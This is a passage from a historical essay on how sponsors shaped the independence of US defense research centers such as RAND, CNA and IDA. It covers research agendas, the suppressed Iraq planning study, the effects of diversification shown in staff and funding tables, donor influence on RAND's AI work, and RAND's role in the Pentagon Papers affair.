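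Anniversary books tend to feature ideas that turned out well, so these cases are weak evidence of how often RAND was right. Builder wrote that anyone at RAND with a radical idea had to get past skeptical colleagues and "a nervous management" before taking it to the Air Force, and he thought some of the managers' worries about challenging clients were justified. Proposals dropped at that stage would never have caused an open dispute with the Air Force, so the number of known disputes probably understates how much the sponsor's wishes affected RAND's work.

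## Who chooses the questions and who releases the answers

The B-70 dispute was about a conclusion that the Air Force disliked. A sponsor that never interferes with conclusions can still control its advisers by deciding which questions they study and who reads the answers.

An analyst can be free to decide what answer to give but have no say over the question or who hears the answer. In the mid-1970s Larry Cohan, of the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), was aboard an aircraft carrier with Admiral Isaac Kidd. In front of a visiting senator, Kidd asked him how many of 40 Soviet missiles would hit the ship. Cohan said he needed time to work it out. Kidd later shouted at him for not giving a number, but Cohan refused to make one up. A few months afterwards Kidd asked for Cohan as his analyst at the Pentagon because of that refusal. *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs, 2017) presents this as proof of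 the center's independence, although Kidd chose both the question and the audience. CNA published the book itself and would naturally favor such stories.

### What RAND could start and refuse

RAND's 1946 contract gave it an unusually wide choice of subjects. The contract covered "the broad subject of intercontinental warfare, other than surface," which could include almost anything to do with bombers, missiles or defenses against them. In 1950 RAND assigned a team of psychologists to study how groups running complex machines behave under stress. By 1953 their research had led to a training system that the Air Force used throughout its Air Defense Command.

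RAND could also refuse work, as it did with manufacturers' proposals and some air defense research, but the Air Force then found other people to do it. Because a sponsor can usually take refused work elsewhere, the freedom to refuse is worth less than the freedom to start research. Without the freedom to start research, a question that no sponsor will pay for may go unanswered.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, agencies and centers typically decided case by case who could release the results. The Air Force sometimes shared RAND's work generously. For example, it gave the Army a RAND study that helped lead to the Army's Hawk air defense missile.

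### How the Air Force approves a study

By the 1990s the Air Force and RAND chose studies through a formal procedure, described in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE Annual Report Fiscal Year 1993*. Anyone in the Air Force or at RAND could suggest a study. The two sides talked throughout the year about what research the Air Force needed and whether RAND had the people, data and methods to do it. Each September they agreed on a research plan for the year, which needed approval from the Air Force Advisory Group, a panel of senior officials chaired by the Vice Chief of Staff. About 20 percent of the research in 1993 was "direct assistance," either quick answers or longer analysis in response to specific requests.

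By 2013 every project also needed a general, or a civilian of equal rank, to sponsor it and stay involved, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013). The rule is sensible, since a general who has sponsored a study is more likely to read it. But there might be no general willing to sponsor a question that would embarrass every part of the Air Force, and outsiders would probably never learn that RAND had suggested it.

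RAND argued in 1993 that it was more independent because the Air Force did not let officers' reactions to particular findings affect RAND's funding. The sponsor's control over the research agenda weakens that protection, because a general who disliked a study can leave the budget alone and still oppose the follow-up when the next research plan comes up for approval.

Researchers can still change the question after the Air Force has approved a subject, as Albert Wohlstetter's team did with overseas bases. To prevent this, a sponsor would have to supervise the work so closely that it would be doing part of the research itself.

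Finished studies reach a much larger audience than one general's office, but not the public. They circulate widely inside the Defense Department, and copies go to the Defense Technical Information Center, which the U.S. Air Force describes as open to a broad range of qualified people in government and business.

### Money for questions the sponsor did not ask

The Navy tried several ways of getting research that looked beyond its immediate problems. In 1953 it set up an Operations Research Group for long-range planning. The Office of Naval Research wanted the group to study only that office's problems, and the group worked in its customer's offices. It never had more than eight scientists, many people thought it achieved little, and it closed in 1957.

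The Naval Warfare Analysis Group, founded in 1956, had a little more distance because it looked ten years or more ahead, while a sister group dealt with the Navy's current needs. According to Boroughs, it studied tilt-wing aircraft for landing Marines more than 25 years before the V-22, a similar aircraft with tilting rotors. But it had only ten scientists when the Navy merged it into the new CNA in 1962.

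The University of Rochester obtained a much larger allowance five years later. The Navy was unhappy with the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, which had managed CNA since 1962, and complained that CNA's studies were late, unrealistic and of poor quality. It considered RAND and the Stanford Research Institute as replacements, then decided that a university would be best.

Rochester agreed to take over on the condition that CNA spend 23 percent of its budget on research it initiated itself and another 5 percent on research at the university that might be useful to the Navy. The contract, which took effect on August 1, 1967, also provided for wider distribution of CNA's studies and gave the center's director a more prominent place in the Navy's councils. The Navy was looking for its second new host in five years, which presumably helped Rochester bargain.

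The organizations that formed CNA had a combined budget of about $4.1 million in 1962, so 23 percent would have been roughly $950,000 a year, more than four times the Naval Warfare Analysis Group's budget. A fixed share has an advantage over a general promise of free inquiry because an accountant can check whether the center received it. The center also doesn't have to ask permission for each question. But the Navy still decided the size of the whole budget.

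CNA's work on the Soviet navy shows why a sponsor might want to pay for such research. In the 1970s most American naval planners expected Soviet submarines to attack shipping across the open oceans, as German submarines had. James McConnell and two colleagues at CNA read Soviet naval journals closely and concluded that Moscow would instead keep most of its navy near home to protect its missile submarines. One admiral asked what they had been smoking. Secret intelligence later confirmed their view, which became a foundation of American naval strategy in the 1980s. It is unclear whether the 23 percent paid for this work, but a navy confident in its own view would have been unlikely to order it.

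How long CNA kept the 23 percent is also unclear. In 1983, after a competition, the Navy replaced Rochester with the Hudson Institute, and in 1990 CNA became an independent nonprofit. Each change gave the Navy a chance to renegotiate. Rochester's president, W. Allen Wallis, had chaired CNA's board since 1967, and a CNA annual report credits him with "framing and preserving" CNA's special relationship with the Navy. But he had left for the State Department before Hudson took over.

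The Navy's own questions seem to have come to take up more of the analysts' time. After 1970, the share of analysts on field assignments at the Operations Evaluation Group, CNA's oldest division, rose from little more than 30 percent to over half. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that exploratory research had "lost center stage" at the study centers generally, though they still did some. CNA reports that in 2010 it "initiated" an analysis of military procedures for limiting civilian casualties, alongside larger studies of the subject. This could mean that CNA chose the question, or only that it started the work that year.

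The evidence is clearer for the promise of wider distribution. During the Rochester years, the Center for Naval Analyses published and updated an index of its unrestricted publications, with abstracts. The index included staff books and articles as well as formal reports.

### When the sponsor shares the authorship

Rochester's terms relied on people being able to tell which studies were CNA's own. Making that distinction was harder at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) because of its ties to the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG).

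Defense Secretary James Forrestal founded the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) in December 1948 to get impartial advice on weapons while the military services disagreed about basic strategy. The group had about 50 professionals, half of them officers and half civilians. It had trouble hiring scientists on civil service terms and had produced only 15 reports by 1955, according to *Analytical Support for the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, a history that the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) wrote for the Joint Chiefs in 1979.

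From 1956 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) supplied the civilian analysts for the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG). WSEG assigned their tasks, arranged their access to information and lent them officers. A WSEG board reviewed their finished work and arranged its distribution and publication. One man held senior posts at both IDA and WSEG, so an analyst who objected to a change would have had to complain to a boss who also worked for WSEG.

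The reform of late 1962 ended the double posts and kept the review board out of IDA's daily work. The officers protested that they were losing control of the studies, which is good evidence that they had controlled them before. They also worried that the work would be less secure and less responsive to real needs, and the Pentagon gave WSEG back part of its authority over the IDA division.

The officers had a point, because reports issued in the name of a Pentagon group could reasonably include the military's views. A cleaner solution would have been for IDA to sign its own studies and for the officers to publish a separate reply. IDA's 1979 history comes close to this, as it carries a notice that publication does not indicate the Defense Department's endorsement. The Pentagon had already closed WSEG in September 1976. After 1967, the group had increasingly become an intermediary between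 Pentagon offices and the contractors doing their studies.

### The Army and the Iraq planning study

The Army used its control over publication to withhold the unclassified version of RAND's completed study of planning for postwar Iraq. RAND worked on the study for 18 months and submitted it, under the title "Rebuilding Iraq," in the summer of 2005, in both secret and unclassified versions. The researchers hoped that publishing the unclassified version would help the public debate on how to prepare for future conflicts.

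Michael Gordon of the New York Times obtained a draft and disclosed the story on February 11, 2008. History News Network's *Army Buried Study Faulting Iraq Planning* reprinted part of his article. The American Prospect (2008) quoted Gordon as saying that the draft identified problems with nearly every organization that had a role in planning the war. Those organizations included the White House, the Defense Department and Central Command, the military headquarters in charge of the invasion.

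The Army said the analysts had in some cases taken "a broader perspective" than desired, as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Today's Must Read*. Mother Jones' *Army Buried Iraq Post-War Planning Study* (2008) gave a different reason, that the Army feared angering Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and the White House. Both reasons could be true, because the broader perspective extended the study to the Army's superiors. But the Army held the study back for another year and a half after Rumsfeld left office in December 2006, so fear of him cannot be the whole explanation.

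The Army could reasonably expect a study it paid for to stay on the subject, so its complaint about scope deserves consideration. But RAND could hardly have explained the failures of planning without discussing the civilians and commanders who did much of it. The Army also had 18 months to object to the scope, but it waited until RAND had delivered the study and then used the objection as a reason to withhold it.

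Army regulations already forbade officials to censor or withhold analyses that criticized the Army, as the Las Vegas Sun's *Reconstruction disaster* (2008) pointed out, but the rule did not get the study published. Perhaps the complaint about scope offered a way around the rule, particularly since much of the study's criticism was aimed at people outside the Army.

The study became public on June 30, 2008, about three years after RAND submitted it and less than five months after Gordon's story. Talking Points Memo's *Buried RAND Report to Resurface Today* noted the planned release, and Small Wars Journal added the study to its website that day in *Occupation Plan for Iraq Faulted in Army History* (2008). Press attention probably did more to get the study released than the regulation had. The Army had meanwhile produced its own history of the occupation, nearly 700 pages long, which also faulted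 the plan, so it was evidently willing to publish criticism of the occupation by its own historians.

### Security review and the case for private advice

Security review has a narrower purpose than the Army's decision did. A security reviewer looks for information that would help an enemy, and can remove it or limit the study to readers with clearances. *Search and Screening*, a book by the Navy's wartime analysts on finding submarines, stayed classified for more than a decade after the war because its methods were valuable.

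Suppression means withholding a study because of what it concludes. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from legitimate secrecy, since an official who wants to suppress a study can call it sensitive. One practical test is whether the reviewer can identify the dangerous passages and would release the rest. RAND had already prepared an unclassified version of the Iraq study, and the Army's stated objection was to its scope.

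Sponsors also have a serious argument for keeping some advice private even when it contains no military secrets. A general may want to know whether his program is failing before he decides what to tell Congress. If he expects to read the answer in a newspaper, he may not ask. A strict publication rule could therefore lead sponsors to ask a center safer questions.

Publicity can also distort a study. In 1958 a projection by the Navy's analysts suggested that the United States would be poorly placed to deter a Soviet attack in the early 1960s. According to Boroughs, the prediction helped set off the political alarm over a "missile gap," and in the uproar people easily overlooked the study's proposals for closing it. The outcry over Paul Kecskemeti's book on surrender came the same year.

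Advice can also be useful without being public. After the 1991 Gulf War, CNA prepared 14 classified volumes for the Navy and four for the Marine Corps, and officers throughout the fleet used them to learn from the war.

These arguments are strongest for quick answers and for decisions that officials have not yet made, and much weaker for a study of past mistakes. By the summer of 2005, the invasion of Iraq was more than two years old, and it is hard to see which pending decision the Army could have protected by withholding an unclassified account of the planning.

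## Adding other sponsors: what diversification bought and what it cost

Freedom to choose questions and publish answers is worth little to a center that could not survive upsetting its sponsor. In the early 1960s RAND still did most of its work for the Air Force, so it had good reason to look for other clients.

### From one client to many

RAND's nearest new sponsor was in the Pentagon. The office of Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted the kind of analysis RAND did, so RAND began working for it as well as for the Air Force. RAND also took contracts from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's central research office. The agency and McNamara's staff paid for RAND's interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors. The Office of Technology Assessment traced the work of the National Defense Research Institute, RAND's current center for the Secretary's office, back to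 at least the 1960s.

President Johnson then gave the civilian agencies a reason to hire RAND. A whole department at RAND had worked on a new budgeting system for the Pentagon, and in August 1965 Johnson ordered the rest of the federal government to adopt it. Welfare and housing agencies now needed analysts who understood the system, and many of those analysts worked at RAND.

RAND's leaders disagreed about how far to diversify. Franklin Collbohm, its president, saw the Air Force as its proper client and was wary of work for the Secretary of Defense's office. Henry Rowen, an economist who had worked on the bomber-base study with Albert Wohlstetter, wanted RAND to study cities, poverty and health as well as defense. He had left RAND for McNamara's Pentagon and then the Bureau of the Budget.

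Both men had a point. Collbohm's threat to close RAND in 1962 worked because the Air Force thought it could not do without RAND, and an adviser becomes that hard to replace by staying close to one client. Rowen's approach would make such threats unnecessary, because RAND could survive losing the argument. The trustees in effect settled the matter in 1967 by choosing Rowen to succeed Collbohm, although Rowen left a few years later, after the leak of the Pentagon Papers.

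In 1968 RAND started working for New York City under Mayor John Lindsay, on policing, fire protection, housing and health. The next year the city and RAND set up the New York City-RAND Institute to run these projects. In the institute's best-known work, analysts modeled how quickly fire engines could reach fires from different stations, and the city used the models in deciding which fire companies to close or move. Critics later blamed the closures for letting fires spread through poor neighborhoods. Like the Air Force, the city had a stake in the results. It was short of money and stood to benefit from a finding that it could manage with fewer fire companies, as the Air Force did from a finding that it needed bombers.

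The institute closed in 1975, when New York nearly went bankrupt. RAND survived because the city was only one of its clients.

Federal social programs were a steadier source of income. In the 1970s, RAND used federal money to begin its Health Insurance Experiment, which measured how charging patients part of the price of care affects its cost, its quality and people's health. RAND still lists the experiment among its landmark studies. The Department of Health and Human Services now pays RAND more than the Air Force does.

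MITRE diversified even earlier, partly for technical reasons. Air traffic control uses much of the same technology as air defense, so in 1959, a year after its founding, MITRE took a contract from the Federal Aviation Administration. It began work on NASA's mission control centers in 1966. Spending limits gave it another reason to diversify. A ceiling imposed in 1964 applied only to MITRE's Air Force work, but one imposed in 1968 covered everything it did for the Defense Department. That year MITRE's board amended its charter, which had limited it to government work, to allow other clients. By 1973 it had a contract with the United Kingdom.

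In 1975 nondefense projects took up 46 percent of the professional hours at RAND and 37 percent at MITRE. Air Force work made up less than half of the total at each.

### What a cut would have done

The staff figures give a rough idea of how much safer RAND had become. To find how much of its work a center would lose in a cut, multiply the sponsor's share of the work by the size of the cut. Suppose the Air Force had halved its orders, which is roughly what the first version of RAND's 1961 budget would have done:

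| Year | Total staff | Air Force staff | Air Force share | Staff left after a halving | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1,100 | 900 | 82% | 650 | 41% |
| 1973 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 800 | 20% |

Most organizations can survive the painful loss of a fifth of their staff, but losing two-fifths would probably have ended whole fields of research at RAND.

The table makes RAND's search for clients look more successful than it was, because the Air Force was also withdrawing. Between 1963 and 1973, the number of people on Air Force projects fell by about 500, while the number on other work rose from about 200 to 600. The Air Force's cuts alone would have lowered its share from 82 percent to 67 percent and left RAND with 600 people. If the Air Force had made no cuts, the new work would have lowered the share to 60 percent, and RAND would have had 1,500 people.

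Air Force cuts and new clients both reduced the Air Force's share of RAND's funding, but only the new clients would have made RAND stronger. A center that shrinks because its main sponsor is leaving looks more diversified, even though it may be in serious trouble. The two causes are also hard to separate, since some of the cuts were probably a reaction to the new clients.

The calculation also assumes that RAND could keep everyone who was not working for the Air Force and that nobody could switch projects. But a good economist might move from studying aircraft maintenance to studying hospital costs, while a specialist in bomber tactics would have more trouble.

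### What the new clients cost

The Air Force had expected RAND to keep its confidences as a lawyer would, and it had reasons beyond jealousy to resent RAND's work for the Secretary of Defense. In budget disputes, the Secretary's analysts looked for weaknesses in programs the Air Force wanted to keep. RAND knew about many of those weaknesses because Air Force officers had explained them. Even if nobody at RAND ever repeated a confidence, officers could not be sure of that, so it was prudent to tell RAND less.

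More clients can therefore mean less access, and RAND's advice was better than a university professor's largely because of that access. RAND could assign different people to each client, but they would still report to the same president. Law firms usually avoid the problem by refusing to represent both sides, but RAND could do that only by giving up one of its largest customers.

The Air Force also decided that RAND was no longer responsive to its needs. RAND reports this complaint in its own history of its first 25 years. The complaint could mean that studies arrived too late to be useful or that they reached unwelcome conclusions, so it is hard to tell how much of it was about new clients taking up the staff's time.

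Companies objected for a different reason. A center that looked for outside work competed with firms already in the market, using expertise the Pentagon had paid it to acquire. By 1976 critics were accusing the diversified centers of "poaching."

The complaint was fair, but the centers often had few alternatives. The ceilings on their defense funding had not kept up with inflation, so they had to reduce their staff or find other work. Some also suffered sudden budget cuts late in the fiscal year, which led to layoffs and made it harder to hire and keep good people. According to the Pentagon's own 1976 account, the centers that had diversified came through these years well.

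### Encouraged in 1969, restrained in 1976

The government first encouraged the centers to diversify and then changed its mind. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird urged Aerospace and the defense centers generally to do more nondefense work, even though the Pentagon did not intend to cut their funding. Congress had asked for military technology to help with domestic problems, and Laird wanted the civilian economy to benefit from Pentagon spending on weapons and space, so his request had little to do with the centers' independence.

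By the mid-1970s the size and number of the centers were causing concern, and the Pentagon's research director, Malcolm Currie, ordered a year of studies. In February 1976 a task force of outside experts wholeheartedly endorsed the centers and called the ceilings outdated. But while Currie was still writing his plan, three of the four congressional committees that controlled the centers' budgets and ceilings acted against the centers, even though the defense budget as a whole was growing.

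Currie sent his plan to Congress that June. Under the plan, Aerospace was to stop diversifying and give up its existing nondefense work. MITRE was to turn its defense work in Bedford, Massachusetts, into a separate FFRDC and move most of its other business to its office in McLean, Virginia. RAND was to separate its Air Force work, which it named Project AIR FORCE, from the rest of the corporation. Congress accepted the plan, and the Pentagon carried out most of it, though some of MITRE's defense work stayed in Virginia.

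Separate units made it easier for the Air Force to see what it was paying for, and for companies to see where a center's special privileges ended. But with separate units, diversification protects the operator more than the center. Project AIR FORCE still has one main sponsor. If the Air Force halved its orders, RAND would survive, but the analysts in Project AIR FORCE would keep their jobs only if RAND could find them work in its other divisions. Aerospace was worse off, because the plan took away its other work and left it with the Pentagon.

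The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers* (1995) took a similar position two decades later. The board's task force wanted operators to diversify beyond their core work only when the Pentagon judged this to be in the country's interest. It considered and rejected two other options. One would have let a nonprofit parent compete for outside work through a clearly separate division. The other would have replaced FFRDC status in the Defense Department with contracts of up to 15 years. The task force thought both would endanger the close relationship between center and sponsor, although it found the choice difficult for Aerospace and MITRE.

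The task force's list of what made a good center included "independence from interests that may conflict with sponsor interests." By that standard, a second client is a possible source of bias, but it also gives some protection to an adviser who may have to disappoint the first. The task force had good reason to worry about divided loyalties, yet its policy would have left the centers more dependent on the Pentagon.

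The Defense Science Board also admitted that the centers wanted to diversify partly because of the spending caps. It said its policy would not work unless the caps were removed, but Congress kept a ceiling.

### Several clients, one department

Three of RAND's four FFRDCs have sponsors inside the Defense Department, so the four centers are not four independent sources of support. According to RAND, the center for the Office of the Secretary of Defense also works for the Navy, the Marine Corps and the joint commands.

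These clients do protect RAND from one another. A study that annoys the Army may not bother the Air Force, and may even please it. Officials above the Air Force were able to rescue RAND's budget in 1961 because they did not have to share the Air Force's view of RAND.

Having three defense sponsors protects RAND much less against someone with power over all three than against any one of them. The Secretary of Defense can overrule each military service, the same congressional committees vote on their budgets, and the defense ceiling applies to all three centers. If a study angers the Secretary, RAND could have trouble with all three sponsors at once. Its protection depends on how many people can independently decide to keep funding it, and that number is smaller than the number of contracts.

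### RAND's money now

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025, excluding subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. InfluenceWatch, which tracks the funding of advocacy groups and think tanks, reproduced RAND's breakdown for fiscal year 2022, when the total was $356.2 million. The table combines some of the smaller categories.

| Source (millions of dollars) | 2022 | 2025 | Share in 2025 |
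|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Secretary's office and other national security agencies | 62.1 | 82.1 | 17% |
| Air Force | 47.4 | 55.7 | 12% |
| Army | 41.8 | 47.1 | 10% |
| Health and Human Services | 55.7 | 72.6 | 15% |
| Homeland Security | 54.3 | 58.3 | 12% |
| Other federal agencies | 11.6 | 18.4 | 4% |
| Gifts and foundations | 32.6 | 91.4 | 19% |
| All other sources | 50.7 | 44.1 | 9% |

If the Air Force halved its payments today, RAND would lose about 6 percent of its revenue, so the Air Force can no longer threaten RAND's existence. The revenue figure is not strictly comparable with the staff figures for 1963 and 1973, but the change since then is very large.

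RAND still depends on the federal government as a whole, which supplied 71 percent of its revenue in 2025. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* give a higher federal share, 92 percent, up from 89 percent the year before, but that figure covers only American contracts and grants and leaves out gifts and RAND's foreign subsidiaries. If all three defense lines fell by half, RAND would lose about 20 percent of its revenue. In 1973, the Air Force alone could have forced it to cut the same proportion of its staff. Health and Human Services has no stake in a dispute over bombers, but an administration that wanted to cut outside research everywhere could cut funding from all of these agencies at once.

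RAND's savings offer some protection against that, though they fall short of the full year's reserve that Frank Stanton wanted in the 1960s. At the end of September 2025, RAND had about $376 million that it could have drawn on within a year, including investments that its board had set aside. That would have covered about eight months of expenses, which were $544 million for the year. RAND also had a $75 million line of credit. Unlike a second federal client, a reserve would still help if RAND's federal clients all turned against it at once.

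RAND received only $2.9 million from private companies in 2025, so its search for clients has not made it noticeably dependent on them.

### A donor with its own concerns

More than half of RAND's growth between 2022 and 2025 came from gifts and foundations. RAND's audited accounts show an even steeper rise in contributions alone, from $32.7 million in fiscal year 2024 to $96.7 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is higher than the one on RAND's funding page partly because the accounts include unconditional pledges that RAND has not yet collected. One donor, not named in the accounts, had promised about 68 percent of the uncollected gifts.

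This money can pay for research that no government client has requested. RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be too big, complex or new for its clients. The University of Rochester had to negotiate a fixed share of the Navy's money to get the same freedom for the Center for Naval Analyses. But donors have interests too, and about $72 million of the contributions in 2025 came with restrictions on how or when RAND could use them.

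RAND's work on AI has led to a dispute about one such donor. In 2023 RAND began receiving large grants from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile based on tax filings, counts nine grants worth $39.3 million from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024, some of which may not have been for AI. Coefficient Giving gave RAND another $10 million in September 2025 for AI evaluation and testing, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).

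The grants became controversial in late 2023, when journalists reported that RAND had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy believed that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Critics said it was using RAND's reputation to bring that concern into federal policy, drawing attention away from problems that AI was already causing. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to leading AI companies. Moskovitz, for example, had invested in Anthropic, which could gain from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

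RAND's published answer on funding is general and does not mention these grants. RAND says that its research is "guided solely by evidence and data," however a project is funded, and that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies. Both statements could be true, but the second supports part of the critics' case, because a donor can change what federal officials read about without changing any findings.

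The critics showed that Open Philanthropy and RAND's AI researchers had similar concerns, but not that RAND had changed a conclusion to please the donor. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked on catastrophic risks long before he joined RAND in 2022, so Open Philanthropy may have paid for work that he already wanted to do. That would be less troubling than pressure, but RAND's research agenda would still depend partly on which of its interests a wealthy donor shared.

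Good Ventures has limited power over RAND as a whole. It gave roughly $20 million a year in 2023 and 2024, well under half of what the Air Force paid in 2025. Its influence is more likely to matter inside the AI program, because a donor that supplies a few percent of an organization's income can still supply most of the money for one subject. The analysts who work on that subject may then depend on one funder about as much as RAND did in 1963.

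RAND publishes the names of donors who give at least $100,000 a year, so readers can take their interests into account. Its list for 2025 includes Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long paid for research on the dangers of AI. At least some of the money Coefficient Giving recommended was an unrestricted gift, which RAND could spend as it liked. Such a gift gives the donor less control than a grant for a particular study would, although RAND presumably knows what sort of work would encourage another gift.

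## Access to secrets as leverage: RAND and the Pentagon Papers

A donor or client who dislikes RAND's work can withhold money. The Pentagon can also withhold classified information, which RAND usually cannot get from anyone else. An analyst who isn't allowed to see a missile's range or a war plan can say little about either, even with ample funding.

Reading a classified document requires three permissions. The organization needs a facility clearance to hold the document, and the employee needs both a personal clearance and a "need to know" what it contains. The government grants the clearances, but in the 1960s RAND's own security officers normally applied the need-to-know rule inside its buildings.

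Withdrawing access to secrets takes effect faster than cutting a budget. RAND's 1961 budget cut was reversed before the request went to Congress, but losing a facility clearance stops classified work immediately, for every client. Defense work took up about 54 percent of RAND's professional hours in 1975, so if nearly all of it required access to secrets, losing the clearance would have idled about half of RAND at once. By comparison, RAND would have lost only a fifth of its staff if the Air Force had halved its orders in 1973.

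Officials can also restrict access in smaller ways, sometimes without meaning to punish anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment found that Cold War secrecy rules sometimes kept information from research centers whose studies would have benefited from it. In 1971 the American military command in Vietnam barred David Elliott, who had interviewed prisoners and defectors for RAND, from returning for another project. The command let him in only after White House staff pressured it, as the historian Edwin Moise relates in Martini, Brigham and colleagues' *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010). Elliott then reported that American and South Vietnamese operations had devastated the countryside.

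### The Pentagon's secret history

In June 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked for a history of American involvement in Vietnam. In testimony reproduced in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*, Morton Halperin, the Pentagon official who oversaw the project, said he and his colleagues had expected six or eight people to finish it in three or four months. It took 35 researchers more than a year, according to Time.

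Many of the researchers who wrote the Pentagon Papers came from RAND, but the history was not a RAND study. They worked in Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's office under Leslie Gelb, a Pentagon official. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *What The Press Missed About the Pentagon Papers*, Gelb recalled McNamara's written instruction to "let the chips fall where they may." The CIA sent Gelb an enormous number of documents, but McNamara did not tell the Secretary of State about the project.

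The finished study had 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages, 3,000 of history and 4,000 of government documents. Gelb and Halperin marked it "Top Secret—Sensitive." "Sensitive" was not an official classification, and they added it to warn that disclosure could be embarrassing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*. Halperin testified that his instructions were to hide the study's existence from anyone who did not need to know about it, including members of Congress and White House officials.

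### How RAND came to hold it

Around the end of 1968 Halperin, Gelb and their superior, Paul Warnke, were preparing to leave the Pentagon with the Johnson administration. They wanted somewhere secure to keep their papers, including the history. Halperin telephoned Henry Rowen, RAND's president, and they agreed on unusual terms:

- RAND would lock the papers in a separate top secret safe, outside its normal system for tracking such documents. Rowen or the head of RAND's Washington office would control them personally.
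- Halperin, Gelb and Warnke could see the papers whenever they liked.
- Anyone at RAND who wanted to read them would need approval from two of the three.

Halperin avoided the normal system because it would have listed the history in RAND's inventories, which Air Force and Defense Department inspectors could read, and some of those inspectors were not supposed to know that the history existed. RAND was therefore hiding a Defense Department document from the department's inspectors, as a favor to officials who were leaving the department.

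Eighteen volumes of the Pentagon Papers arrived at RAND's Washington office in January 1969. RAND's security officer testified at the trial that, to his knowledge, nobody had entered them in the top secret register, given them control numbers or attached cover sheets. He knew of no defense contract that covered them. As far as he knew, proper storage was the only part of RAND's security manual that the staff had followed.

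Halperin said many departing officials took classified papers and later used them in their memoirs. A June 1971 news report in Papers Past says that Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara, left his copy of the history unread in his law firm's vault. RAND presumably agreed to store the papers because such favors kept it close to policymakers. But it had accepted responsibility for secrets without the usual records of who had them.

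### Ellsberg's copies

Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND in the late 1950s, then worked for the Pentagon and spent two years in Vietnam. Rowen, his friend and mentor, brought him back to RAND, where he still had access at the highest levels. In January 1969, Ellsberg drafted questions about the war that Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, sent to the agencies involved, according to UMass Amherst's *Travels with Vann*.

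Ellsberg had also worked on the Pentagon history and now wanted to read the rest of it. Rowen asked Halperin for permission, but Halperin refused after consulting Gelb and Warnke. Rowen asked again, arguing that Ellsberg was studying the lessons of Vietnam under a Defense Department contract and that RAND was storing the papers for them. This time Halperin and Gelb agreed, though Halperin testified that Gelb was reluctant.

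On March 3, 1969, Ellsberg signed a receipt for five of the documents, certifying that he would keep them in his custody and "not reproduce or alter any part." Halperin let him take the history to RAND's headquarters in Santa Monica on condition that it stay outside the normal control system there too.

Ellsberg had become convinced that the Vietnam War was wrong and that the history could help end it. On October 1, 1969, he left RAND's Santa Monica offices with part of the history in his briefcase, according to History News Network's *We're Going to Publish*. He copied it with the help of Anthony Russo, whose consultancy at RAND had ended that August.

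Ellsberg tried Congress before the newspapers. In *Pentagon Papers*, an excerpt from his memoir, he describes giving Senator Charles Mathias a set of the agencies' answers to Kissinger's questions. Mathias was enthusiastic about the answers but did not want to deal with the much longer history. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, did not release the history either.

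Ellsberg left RAND in 1970. According to The Intercept (2023), Neil Sheehan of the New York Times had obtained the Pentagon Papers by March 23, 1971, and had lied to Ellsberg in the process. The Times began publishing them on June 13. Two days later the Justice Department asked a court to stop the newspaper, a request Ellsberg calls the first of its kind in the country's history. On June 30 the Supreme Court allowed publication to resume.

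### Who controlled RAND's secrets

RAND did most of its classified work for the Air Force and the Secretary of Defense's office, but the Office of Industrial Security, rather than either sponsor, directly supervised its handling of secrets. This office was part of the Defense Supply Agency, which bought supplies for the armed forces. After the Pentagon Papers leaked, the office sent military officers to Santa Monica and Washington to retrieve RAND's copies, according to the supply agency's historian (Williams 2019, *Document of the Month*).

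Newton Minow, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, had chaired RAND's board for only a few weeks. He wrote in *Newton Minow recalls what happened to Rand when the Pentagon Papers came out* that the Defense Department canceled RAND's clearance, which "could have shut it down." He flew to Washington to see David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense.

Minow opened with greetings from Bill Hewlett, a RAND trustee and Packard's co-founder at Hewlett-Packard. He then said he would hold a news conference the next morning to explain that the Defense Department had sent Ellsberg to RAND with a top secret clearance. Packard consulted his lawyer, told Minow that the order had come directly from President Nixon, and asked for a few days to renew the clearance. Minow dropped the news conference, and he says Packard kept his word.

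By Minow's account, RAND was without its clearance for days, not months. But he was recalling his own success about forty years later, and he gives no dates. Williams describes officers collecting one set of papers and does not mention a canceled clearance or say how long anyone controlled RAND's other secrets. Sending the officers may have been a first step toward canceling the clearance, or Minow may have remembered a limited order as a full cancellation.

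If Minow was right about Nixon, RAND's other defense clients could hardly have protected it. The Army and the Secretary's office could keep paying RAND after a quarrel with the Air Force, but neither could overrule the president on access to secrets. RAND got its clearance back because its chairman could embarrass the administration, and a trustee who had started a company with the deputy secretary also helped. When Franklin Collbohm threatened to close RAND in 1962, he could at least rely on the Air Force's need for its work.

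Minow's argument was also only partly true. Pentagon officials had put the history in RAND's safe and approved Ellsberg's access to it. But Rowen had rehired Ellsberg, and after Halperin refused to give Ellsberg access, Rowen asked again.

### The search for someone to blame

The Defense Supply Agency's inquiry put the blame on Ellsberg and RAND. Its director, Lieutenant General Wallace Robinson, briefed Pentagon and White House staff on four findings:

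- RAND had moved the history to California without telling the agency.
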